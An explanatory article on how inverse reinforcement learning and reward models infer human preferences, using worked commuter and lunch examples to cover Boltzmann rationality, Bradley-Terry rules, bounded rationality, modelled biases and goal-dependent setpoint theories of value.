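# Testing AI's Models of Human Behaviour with Psychology and Computational Neuroscience

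## How a machine infers a reward from human behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Engineers use it when they cannot specify the goal themselves. For example, they record people driving or choosing routes and fit a mathematical description of what those people wanted. A related method trains chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. Both methods rely on assumptions about how people value outcomes and make choices. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied valuation and choice for decades, and their experiments can test those assumptions.

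### From reward to behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known aim and computes behaviour. For example, a commuter might have two ways of getting home. The direct train takes 40 minutes. The other route involves a change and takes 30 minutes if she makes the connection, which she does four evenings in five, and 60 if she misses it.

A state is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, which here means her location and the time. Her actions are the trains she can board. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so "always go direct" and "toss a coin at the ticket barrier" are both policies.

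A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the model assumes that the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose the commuter loses 0.1 for every minute she spends travelling and cares about nothing else. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full size. The agent therefore tries to maximise the discounted sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. Discounting hardly matters over a single journey home, so the figures below leave it out.

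The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards under a given policy. Q(s,a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. For the commuter leaving her office, the direct train has a Q of −4.0. The route with the change takes 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 minutes on average, so its Q is −3.6. If she misses her connection, the value of her state drops sharply at once, even though the only reward she has lost so far is for the minutes already spent. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q, so hers takes the route with the change every evening.

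### The inverse problem

In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to supply a reward function for an artificial agent to pursue. They favoured inferring the reward over copying the policy because the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The commuter's policy is useless outside her own two stations, but a machine that knew how much she minds each minute could plan her a route through a city she has never visited.

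Their basic case has finitely many states, a reward that depends on the state alone, and a person who always takes the best action. Label that action a₁ in every state. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under a₁, let Pₐ be the same table for some other action, and let R be the list of rewards. The observed policy is optimal exactly when

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

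The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, is the value of each state under the policy. So the condition requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under a₁ as under any other action.

Many reward functions would make the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does so trivially, since no action then beats any other. Ng and Russell therefore had to add rules for choosing among them. They preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next-best one by a wide margin, and they preferred small rewards to large ones. These rules make the problem solvable, but they reflect the researchers' preferences and add no information about the person.

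Researchers have since applied the method to problems far larger than toy examples. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%.

### Why the inference needs a human model

Suppose the commuter takes the direct train every evening, although the other route is four minutes faster on average. An observer who assumes that she knows the odds of missing the connection and chooses optimally must conclude that she cares about something besides time. Perhaps she dislikes changing trains enough to give up four minutes to avoid it. A second observer assumes that she overestimates the risk and thinks she will miss the connection half the time. If she were right, the route with the change would take 45 minutes on average,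 longer than the direct train, so a reward for saving time is enough to explain her choice. The two observers have identical records but attribute different desires to her. If they then tried to improve her commute, the first would remove the change and the second would tell her the true odds.

To infer a reward function from trip records, however many there are, a method must assume a rule for how reward leads to behaviour, called the human model, and run it backwards. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) draw the same distinction for engineers who build robots. A forward model predicts behaviour from goals and beliefs, and any inverse model, which infers goals and beliefs from behaviour, includes a forward model. The usual forward model assumes that people are rational, with some allowance for randomness. Ho and Griffiths object that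 people are not rational, as psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document in the 1970s.

A model of human behaviour is misspecified if it differs from how people actually choose. Some misspecification seems unavoidable. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most IRL algorithms instead use one of three simple models.

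### The three standard human models

Ng and Russell used the simplest model of choice, optimality, in which the person always takes an action with the highest Q and randomises only between exact ties. If she takes the slower train even one evening, that counts as evidence about what she wants, because the model doesn't allow for mistakes.

Boltzmann rationality makes room for it. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

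P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her, and Q assumes the best possible choices from the next step on. The number β measures how closely the person tracks value. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows without limit the model turns back into optimality, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out. The commuter's two routes differ in value by 0.4. With β = 1 she takes the better one on 60% of evenings, and with β = 5 on 88%.

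Maximum causal entropy starts with averages measured from a person's behaviour, such as minutes travelled and changes made per trip. Many policies would reproduce those averages. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the researcher chooses the most random of them because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that "causal" means the entropy at each step is conditioned only on information the agent has by then. The measure includes the randomness in a commuter's choices, but not in whether her connecting train runs late. Equivalently, she can be modelled as maximising reward plus a bonus, αH, at every step, where H is the entropy of her choice and α sets the size of the bonus. H is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

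The resulting policy has the same exponential form as Boltzmann rationality, with 1/α in place of β, but its "soft" Q also counts the future bonuses. The two models coincide for a single choice with no later decisions, but differ over several steps. If one station has two equally good trains home and another has only one such train, the spare train adds nothing for a Boltzmann-rational commuter, because she values each station as if she would choose perfectly once there. Under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, it adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the value of being at the first station. Skalse and Abate suggest that this model might suit real people because someone who knows she makes mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route on which a missed connection would cause a long delay.

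### Two options and the Bradley-Terry rule

Give the Boltzmann-rational person only two options, A and B, and the sum in the formula has two terms. Dividing top and bottom by exp(βQ(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(A) − Q(B)))).

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952 and estimates scores from paired comparisons. The Elo system in chess uses a version of it, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) drew on that analogy when it applied the rule to people's choices between two short clips of an agent's behaviour.

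The same rule now trains reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers. People see two answers to one prompt and choose the better one. The network gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the S-shaped curve in the formula above. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the canonical way to build a reward model, and notes that only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. It also describes the practice as close to IRL, since both try to recover a reward from what people do, though researchers often treat them as separate fields. In both, the learned reward is whatever function results from fitting human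 data.

### One inference, worked through

A person chooses between A and B many times and picks A on 88% of occasions. Under Boltzmann rationality the odds of A against B equal exp(β(Q(A) − Q(B))), so taking logarithms gives

β(Q(A) − Q(B)) = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.

With β = 1, A is worth about 2 more than B. Training a reward model finds the same difference by repeatedly adjusting the scores to reduce the loss. If 88% of judges prefer one answer to another, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the preferred answer scores about 2 higher.

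The inferred gap of 2 depends on the human model as much as on the person. With β = 5, the same choices imply a gap of 0.4, because we can infer only the product of β and the gap from choices between A and B, as with the commuter. If we assume the person always chooses optimally, the gap is zero, because someone who sometimes picks B must be indifferent. The 2017 study of video clips assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever they are looking at. On that assumption, random answers account for 5 of the 88 percentage points, the other 83 come from the 90% of answers that are considered, and the gap rises to about 2.5.

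### What experiments can test

Although nobody can observe the gap of 2 directly, the assumptions that produce it have observable consequences, and experiments on people can test four of them.

- Errors follow the assumed rule. Under Boltzmann rationality the chance of picking the worse of two options depends only on the gap in value, and it falls towards zero as the gap widens. The 10% allowance in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* was already a departure, made because human raters seem to err at some constant rate however obvious the answer.

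- An outcome's value does not depend on the alternatives. Add an option C, exactly as good as B, to the menu of the person above. A's share should fall from 88% to about 79% and B's from 12% to about 11%, with the ratio between them unchanged at 7.3 to 1. If the ratio shifts, then either the values have moved or the error rule is wrong, and a good experiment has to tell which. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this indifference to context among the known limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models, along with the assumption that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C.

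- Reward stays fixed while a person pursues it. The standard reward function takes in states and actions, and a decision to pursue something does not alter it. If the commuter makes a game of beating her own record home, and comes to care about minutes more than she did the week before, then a single function fitted to both weeks describes neither. A modeller can write her current goal into the state, but then has to find out what the goal is.

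- Future reward shrinks exponentially with delay. Someone who takes £100 today over £110 tomorrow has, on this assumption, a daily discount factor below 0.91, and must also take £100 in 30 days over £110 in 31. People who switch to the £110 in the second case break the rule. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting, steep at first and flatter later, fits people better, while most work in IRL keeps to the exponential form.

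How much a failed test matters depends on what one takes human reward to be, and researchers hold three views. The first is that people pursue a fixed reward and make errors. Most IRL research adopts this as a working assumption, as do those who defend Boltzmann rationality. A parallel tradition in economics also infers a fixed reward, but attributes the apparent errors to influences that the person sees and the observer does not. The second view, which Brian Christian studies in a research programme, is that people assign reward through the goals they adopt, so what counts as rewarding changes when the goal does. The third is that an observer cannot tell what a person values from behaviour alone, because different combinations of reward and human model can produce exactly the same actions.

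## The first view: people pursue a fixed reward and make errors

On the first view, a person has one reward function, which stays the same while she acts on it, and she sometimes gets less reward than she could. One argument for this view is that it allows for mistakes, because it separates what people want from what they do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. If reward were only a summary of behaviour, the smoker would want to smoke, and nobody could help them quit.

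The view also keeps the advantage Ng and Russell saw in a reward function, that it is compact and carries over to new settings. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, add that for many useful tasks most of the reward may be clear in advance.

This view then depends on describing the errors well. Some of its defenders use a single noise rule for every kind of error, while others model particular biases, such as impatience or false beliefs.

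### Noise as the price of thinking

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives a theoretical justification for Boltzmann rationality, beyond its being easy to fit. A perfectly rational agent ignores the effort of working out what to do. Ortega and Braun instead considered an agent that weighs expected reward against the amount of information processing needed to decide.

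Suppose the commuter leaves her office with no idea which route is better, so that without thinking she would take either with probability ½. Call these starting probabilities q(a). Thinking moves them to new probabilities p(a), and the relative entropy, Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), measures how far they have moved. It is zero if she ends where she began. Going from a coin toss to certainty takes ln 2, or one bit, and settling on one of eight equally likely options takes three bits. If each unit of information costs her 1/β in reward, she does best by maximising

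F(p) = Σ p(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) this quantity is the free energy, a term from physics, and β sets the exchange rate between information and reward. To find the best p, add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to each p(a) and set the result to zero:

Q(a) − (1/β)(ln(p(a)/q(a)) + 1) − λ = 0.

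Only Q(a) and the ratio p(a)/q(a) differ from one action to another, so ln(p(a)/q(a)) must equal βQ(a) plus a constant. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

p(a) = q(a) exp(βQ(a)) / Σ q(a′) exp(βQ(a′)).

If q is the same for every action it cancels, which leaves Boltzmann rationality.

The commuter's two routes, at 36 and 40 minutes, show why some randomness helps. With β = 5, the thought needed to always choose the faster route counts as 1.4 minutes of travel, for a total of 37.4. Tossing a coin takes no thought and averages 38 minutes. Taking the faster route on 88% of evenings gives the lowest possible total of travel and thought, 37.1 minutes. She doesn't need to calculate this herself. According to *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), someone who merely stops planning early will look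 to an outside observer as if she were maximising F. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) extends the trade-off to sequences of decisions.

The starting probabilities can change what an observer infers. If habit alone would put the commuter on the direct train 80% of the time, then with β = 5 she takes the faster route on 65% of evenings instead of 88%. An observer who ignored the habit would infer that the routes differ in value by 0.12, when they differ by 0.4. Cundy and Filan (2018) explain in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the Boltzmann rule is right for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions. They also note that researchers have used the rule to explain how people bet and how they look at adverts, so the derivation isn't its only support.

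Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object to this derivation in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* because a person would need correct values for all her options to choose with exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. Finding those values is most of the work she was supposed to be saving. Rawat and Rust discuss a version by the economists Matejka and McKay in which people spend effort learning about their options before choosing. It covers only a single choice, and a version for sequences of choices would also have to track how a person's beliefs change as she learns.

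### One rule for many kinds of behaviour

The Boltzmann formula can be applied to any set of options, as long as each has a value. Jeon and colleagues used this to interpret very different kinds of evidence with one rule, which they call reward-rational choice.

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk. If a person guides the arm, she chooses one path out of all the paths it could take. If she watches two recordings and picks the better one, she chooses between two paths. If she pushes the arm away from her laptop, she chooses the altered path over the one it would have followed. If she switches the robot off, she chooses a stationary arm over the rest of the planned movement. In each case, the probability of her choice is exp(β × reward of the result), divided by the sum of the same term over all her options.

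This common form lets a machine combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose the only unknown is how much she minds coffee passing over the laptop. For each possible answer, the machine can calculate the probability of a demonstration, a push and a comparison, and multiply the three probabilities together if they are independent. Her behaviour is informative even when she isn't trying to teach the machine, as when she pushes the arm only to save her laptop.

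To infer a person's preferences from her choices, a machine needs an accurate list of her options. The forum post *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* distinguishes the options a person could have considered from those the machine assumes she considered, and the two may not match. If someone buys plain yoghurt because the strawberry has sold out, a machine that counts strawberry among her options will infer that she prefers plain.

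### The economists' version: hidden reasons

Economists reached the same formula by assuming that people make no errors. Daniel McFadden modelled single choices in 1973, and in 1987 John Rust extended the model to sequences of choices, an approach called dynamic discrete choice.

In Rust's model, as Rawat and Rust present it, each action has a value Q(s,a) that the observer can model and an extra value ε(a) that only the person sees. Tonight the commuter has a heavy bag, which makes changing trains less attractive. She always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so from her side nothing is random. The observer, who can't see the bag, has to average over the possible values of ε. If these are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail and a scale σ, the average is

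P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ).

This is the Boltzmann formula with σ in place of 1/β. Over several steps, Q is the "soft" Q of maximum causal entropy, and the entropy bonus equals the person's average benefit from the influences only she can see.

The two readings fit the same choices but lead to different advice. An app could put the commuter on the faster route every evening. If she sometimes takes the direct train by mistake, the app saves her an average of 29 seconds. If she has a good reason each time, the app leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 15 seconds, because it sometimes makes her change trains with a heavy bag. More records of the same choice would not show which reading is right, since both predict that she takes the faster route on 88% of evenings.

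Economists fit these models to records of real choices and use them to judge policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that economists could not tell from past records what a cut would do. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues fitted a model of car ownership and used it to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. In machine learning, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the closely related maximum-entropy method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in 2008, and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing.

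Rawat and Rust call two of the assumptions restrictive. One is that hidden influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which economists adopted largely because it keeps the calculations manageable. The other is that these influences are independent from one occasion to the next, which is false when, for example, a sprained ankle makes changing trains painful for a month.

### Writing particular biases into the model

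Independent noise also fails to explain why someone repeatedly errs in the same direction. In 2016, Evans and colleagues therefore added two systematic biases, impatience and false beliefs, to the human model. Their simulated agent walks through a small grid of streets looking for lunch and chooses each step by the Boltzmann rule, but either bias can distort the values the rule uses.

Impatience is modelled as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k = 1, and Alice values a doughnut at 6 and a vegetarian meal at a café at 10. At the start, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five, so the doughnut counts for 1.5 and the meal for 1.67, and she sets off for the café. Her route passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut counts for the full 6 and the meal, still two steps away, for only 3.3, so she goes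 in.

Economists call Alice naive because she assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now. A sophisticated agent knows that she would give in at the door, so she takes a longer route to avoid it. The agent can also have false beliefs. She assigns a probability to each fact that affects her plans, such as whether the noodle shop is open, and updates it by Bayes' rule as she walks.

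Evans and colleagues used the model to infer five unknowns from the agent's observed steps: her utilities, her beliefs, the discount constant k, the amount of noise in her choices, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. They initially treated all values within set limits as equally likely, then computed how probable the observed steps were under each combination of values and applied Bayes' rule.

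A walk like Alice's implies either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, the walk also limits what her preferences could be. With the distances above, the café must be worth more than 1.5 times the doughnut to her, or she would not have set out for it, and less than three times, or she would have walked past the shop. A long detour to the café is more ambiguous, because the walker may have been avoiding temptation or heading for a noodle shop that she wrongly believed was open.

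In another example, the agent eats doughnuts twice and takes the detour to the café once. A model with noise alone implies that she prefers doughnuts and that the detour was an accident. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

They then compared the model with human judgement. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two episodes in which a walker favoured the café, followed by either a walk like Alice's or a detour, and rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. In the second, 71 people who knew nothing about the walker's past wrote their own explanations. The three leading types of explanation for each walk were the same for the model and the participants, with false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. In the third, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% inferred that the walker preferred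 the café.

That 54% is close to the model's 59%, but its margin of error is 7 points, so it does not rule out an even split. The walker was also fictional, so there were no real preferences against which to check the inferences. The experiments show that the model interprets behaviour much as people do, but Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement.

Cundy and Filan used a standard of that kind in 2018. They modelled people who plan with ready-made routines, such as taking a taxi, instead of considering every possible route. Someone who takes a taxi across town may never have thought of borrowing a friend's bicycle, so her choice doesn't show that she enjoys taxis. They tested the idea on real players of Wikispeedia, a game in which people click from one Wikipedia article to another in search of a target. Including the routines greatly improved predictions of the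 players' goals.

### Learning the bias from data

To build a bias into a model, a researcher has to know which bias people have. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who blamed hyperbolic discounting instead might wrongly conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing.

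Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the bias instead. They divided behaviour into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns a reward and a map into actions, and trained the network to act as the planner. Nobody can learn both the reward and the planner from behaviour without further assumptions, a point central to the third view, so they tried two different assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks, learns her planner from those, and uses it to infer her reward in the rest. In the other, the observer assumes that she is close to optimal. The network first learns to copy a perfect planner, and training then adjusts the planner and reward together. Both versions also assume that she plans the same way in every task, which they admit is a strong assumption.

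The tests used only simulated people, who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares. The twelve types were an optimal agent and five biased ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The score was the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The average score was 67% when the method assumed that the person was optimal and 80% when it assumed that the person was Boltzmann-rational. The learned planners scored 90% when some rewards were known and 86% when none were.

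This flexibility reduced accuracy, because a neural network only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the optimal agent rose from about 87% to 98%. Without noise, the exact planner also scored at least 96% on four of the five biased agents, although it allowed for none of their biases. On an agent with Boltzmann noise but no bias, it scored 9%. In these grids, ignoring the noise did far more harm than ignoring the bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased agent that eventually reaches the best square still shows the observer where that square is. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and using what psychologists already know about bias.

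### People who repeat their mistakes

Laidlaw and Dragan's model of 2022 contains no particular bias, only the general fact that people are consistent. Under Boltzmann rationality each choice is a fresh draw. If the commuter takes the slower direct train four evenings running, the predicted chance that she takes it on the fifth is still 12%. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies:

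P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that a person can expect from following policy π. Better policies are more likely, but a person keeps to whichever one she has.

Suppose the commuter could have only two policies, one that takes the faster route on 90% of evenings and one that takes the direct train on 90%. If J counts a single evening and β = 5, the faster-route policy starts out about five times as likely as the other. Each evening on the direct train then multiplies the odds of the direct-train policy by nine. After four such evenings, the predicted chance that the commuter takes the direct train again is 90%.

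Laidlaw and Dragan tested this Boltzmann policy distribution on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen. They used the game's reward to predict each player's next action. In all three kitchens tested, Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a network that had learned to imitate people from a separate set of games, even though it started with no human data and had less than three minutes of play to adjust to each player. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial teammates on each human model. Those trained on the policy distribution cooperated better, but they were tested with a simulated human partner, not real people.

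This is stronger evidence against plain Boltzmann noise than a simulation could provide, because the players were real and the researchers knew what the players were trying to achieve. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a human model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, no one can use it to infer the correct reward when it isn't. They left inferring an unknown reward, which is harder, to future work. An observer who has only a record of the commuter's evenings on the direct train still has to decide whether the commuter has a bad habit or likes that train.

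### Foresight that changes with the situation

Standard IRL assumes that people look ahead without limit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that foresight is limited and varies from moment to moment, while the reward stays the same.

Their method has two stages. The first trains several simulated planners on a single shared reward. Each planner adds up the reward over a set number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. Another network learns to distinguish the planners' moves from people's, and training adjusts the reward and the planners to make the two harder to tell apart. The second stage fits a "router" that weights each planner according to the situation. The method might then model a person as looking two steps ahead when facing an oncoming car and ten steps ahead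 on an empty pavement.

The data came from 52 people who crossed a busy road on foot in a simulator and another 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The table gives the percentage of actions each model predicted correctly in episodes that Kim and colleagues held back from training.

| Model | Crossing a road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
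| One limited horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of horizons, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of horizons, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Simply limiting foresight produced most of the improvement on the road crossing, while letting foresight vary with the situation contributed more on the highway. Plain imitation still did better on both tasks, so people's behaviour had regularities that the reward and the horizons together did not capture.

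Changing the human model altered the predictions more than it altered the reward. The rewards learned with limited and unlimited foresight correlated at about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the highway, fairly close to the agreement between repeated runs of a single method. In all ten kinds of crossing situation that Kim and colleagues compared, the learned reward favoured moving forward over standing still, yet in six of them people stood still more often. In the model, people still want to cross, and the waiting comes from how they plan. This fits the first view's account of errors, although two methods can agree on a reward and both be wrong.

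It is less clear that the fitted horizons measure real foresight. People whose horizon varied less tended to report more anxiety (r = −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues controlled for task scores. For highway driving, estimates of how a person's horizon changed near other cars agreed only weakly between training runs.

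### A person who is still learning

The methods described so far assume that the way a person chooses does not change over time. But someone new to cinema may watch every genre before she discovers that she likes thrillers best, and an observer who assumed that her early choices showed her preferences would misjudge her tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2026) model this kind of learning by keeping the true reward fixed and letting the person's estimate of it improve. They prove theorems about this model but have not tested them on people.

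How much an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on how that person makes mistakes. Suppose we know only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, where regret is the reward from the best option minus the reward she got. We can then easily track her favourite option by guessing that it is whatever she chose last, but we can't be certain of anything else about her preferences. For example, someone who only ever watches thrillers has no regret whether she dislikes every other genre or likes all genres equally.

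Suppose that she chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates that converge on her true reward fast enough. The observer can then count her choices and take logarithms, as with options A and B earlier, to estimate the differences in her reward between thrillers, comedies and horror films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks over time, provided that she chooses every option now and then.

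Errors can therefore show how much less a person likes her second choice than her favourite, provided they really do follow the Boltzmann rule. If she always chose perfectly, her choices would reveal only her favourite.

### What would count against a fixed reward

Evidence against one error model does not refute the view that people pursue a fixed reward. When Overcooked players departed from Boltzmann rationality, Laidlaw and Dragan changed the error model and kept the reward. If researchers could always do this, no experiment would count against a fixed reward. To test the view, they have to fit the reward and the error model on some choices and use them to predict others.

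One such prediction is that biases carry over from one task to another. A discount constant fitted to someone's lunch choices should help predict what she buys at the supermarket. Shah and colleagues doubt that this holds across very different tasks, since people may use separate rules of thumb for each. If every task needed its own bias, fitted after the fact, the fixed reward would explain little of people's behaviour.

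A second prediction is that, if errors arise because deliberation takes effort, more thinking time should bring people closer to the option with the highest reward, and time pressure should push them back towards habit. Kim and colleagues propose using time pressure to test whether their fitted horizons reflect foresight. On the first view, time pressure should shorten the horizon and leave the reward unchanged. It would count against the view if people with plenty of time settled on different options depending on where they started, even though they agreed on the facts and had earlier shown the same preferences.

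The most direct challenge to this view would be evidence that the value a person places on an outcome can change in a way that no error of planning or belief explains. The person would have to value the outcome differently because the alternatives had changed or because they had adopted a new goal, while having the same information about it and as much time to think as before.

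## The second view: people assign reward through the goals they adopt

On the second view, a person's choice may look like an error because the researcher's reward function is wrong. A standard model attaches reward to things in the world, such as a doughnut or a shorter journey, but people give things value themselves, often by adopting a goal.

Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, a book about getting machines to behave in line with human values, began a doctorate on human reward at Oxford in 2023. In an interview published as *Brian Christian* (Wood, 2024), he said that computer scientists had in effect written an IOU reading "insert actual model of human decision making here". He illustrated the problem with Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares that they were sour anyway. Christian's reading is that the fox has changed the value he gives the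 grapes. If the fox's reward were fixed, he would want them as much after failing as before.

The fable can be read in other ways. The fox may still like sweet grapes but have changed his belief about how these ones taste, or he may be pretending. Christian offered the fable as a clue and asked two questions. How does a person's voluntary choice of a goal interact with her involuntary sense of how rewarding it will be to achieve? And how do people revise the value of the goal, and of the alternatives, to support the plan they have chosen? He intended to study both questions with simulations and experiments on people.

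His thesis, *What Humans Want: Models of Preference, Choice, and Reward in Minds and Machines*, won a prize at his Oxford college in 2026. As of December 2026, Christian's *Research* page and the University of Oxford's *Brian Christian* page give its title but not its text, so its answers to these questions are not yet public. One paper from his doctoral years, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), is about reward models, not how people revise their goals. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* provides some evidence that people do what the fox did. In its experiments, people who had failed at first underestimated how good later success would feel. A theory of why value might depend on goals comes from other researchers, including Christian's supervisor, Christopher Summerfield.

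### The reward paradox

In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Summerfield asked where a living creature's reward function could come from. A program learning to play Ms. Pac-Man receives its points as a number, through a channel used only for reward. A person playing the same game sees the score on the screen, along with the ghosts and the maze, and the score matters only if she cares about it. Outside games, nobody awards points. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach us through our ordinary senses, and we have to work out what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

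Evolution may have solved the problem by building brains that automatically turn certain sensations into reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic needs such as hunger and fatigue. Even there, the reward depends on the state of the body. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025) traces the reinforcing effect of food to signals that arise after swallowing and reflect the body's stores of energy and nutrients. But a hamburger is also worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian, however hungry they are.

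Standard models also leave out what happens to a reward after someone receives it. Points in a video game disappear from the learning program's environment as soon as it scores them, but food and money stay with a person and change what she needs next.

### Reward as progress towards a setpoint

Juechems and Summerfield's solution starts from an old theory of bodily needs. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to close the gap between their present state and a setpoint, which is a desired level, like the temperature set on a thermostat. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built this idea into reinforcement learning. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire setpoints for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status.

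Write θ for a person's current levels and θ* for her setpoints. Her distance from where she wants to be is

D = (Σ |θ*ᵢ − θᵢ|ᵏ)^(1/k),

where the sum runs over her needs, and the reward for an action is the distance before it minus the distance after. The number k controls how strongly the largest shortfall dominates. With k = 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose the setpoint for food and water is (10, 10) and the person is at (9, 4), so she is slightly hungry and very thirsty. Her distance from the setpoint is √(1² + 6²) ≈ 6.08. One unit of water reduces it to √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.10, for a reward of about 0.98. One unit of food reduces it only to 6, for a reward of about 0.08. Once she has drunk five units of water and reached (9, 9), a unit of food gives a reward of about 0.41, five times as much as before, although she is no hungrier.

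An ordinary model could handle this by treating hunger and thirst as part of her situation. The more distinctive claim is that she can change a setpoint herself. Suppose she decides to eat less and lowers her food setpoint to 9. At (9, 4), a unit of food that would have earned a positive reward under her old setpoint now takes her past her target and earns −0.08.

The standard model is a special case. If k = 1 and levels don't change between actions, each unit of food or water is worth the same amount until she reaches the setpoint. So if an experimenter gives a thirsty monkey juice for every correct answer and stops when the monkey has had enough, the monkey's behaviour will fit a fixed reward.

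In this theory, adopting a goal also simplifies long-term decisions. A student choosing a career by standard planning would have to compare an impossibly large number of futures. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that she first decides to become a lawyer and then takes whatever steps bring her closer to that goal, such as studying tonight instead of seeing friends.

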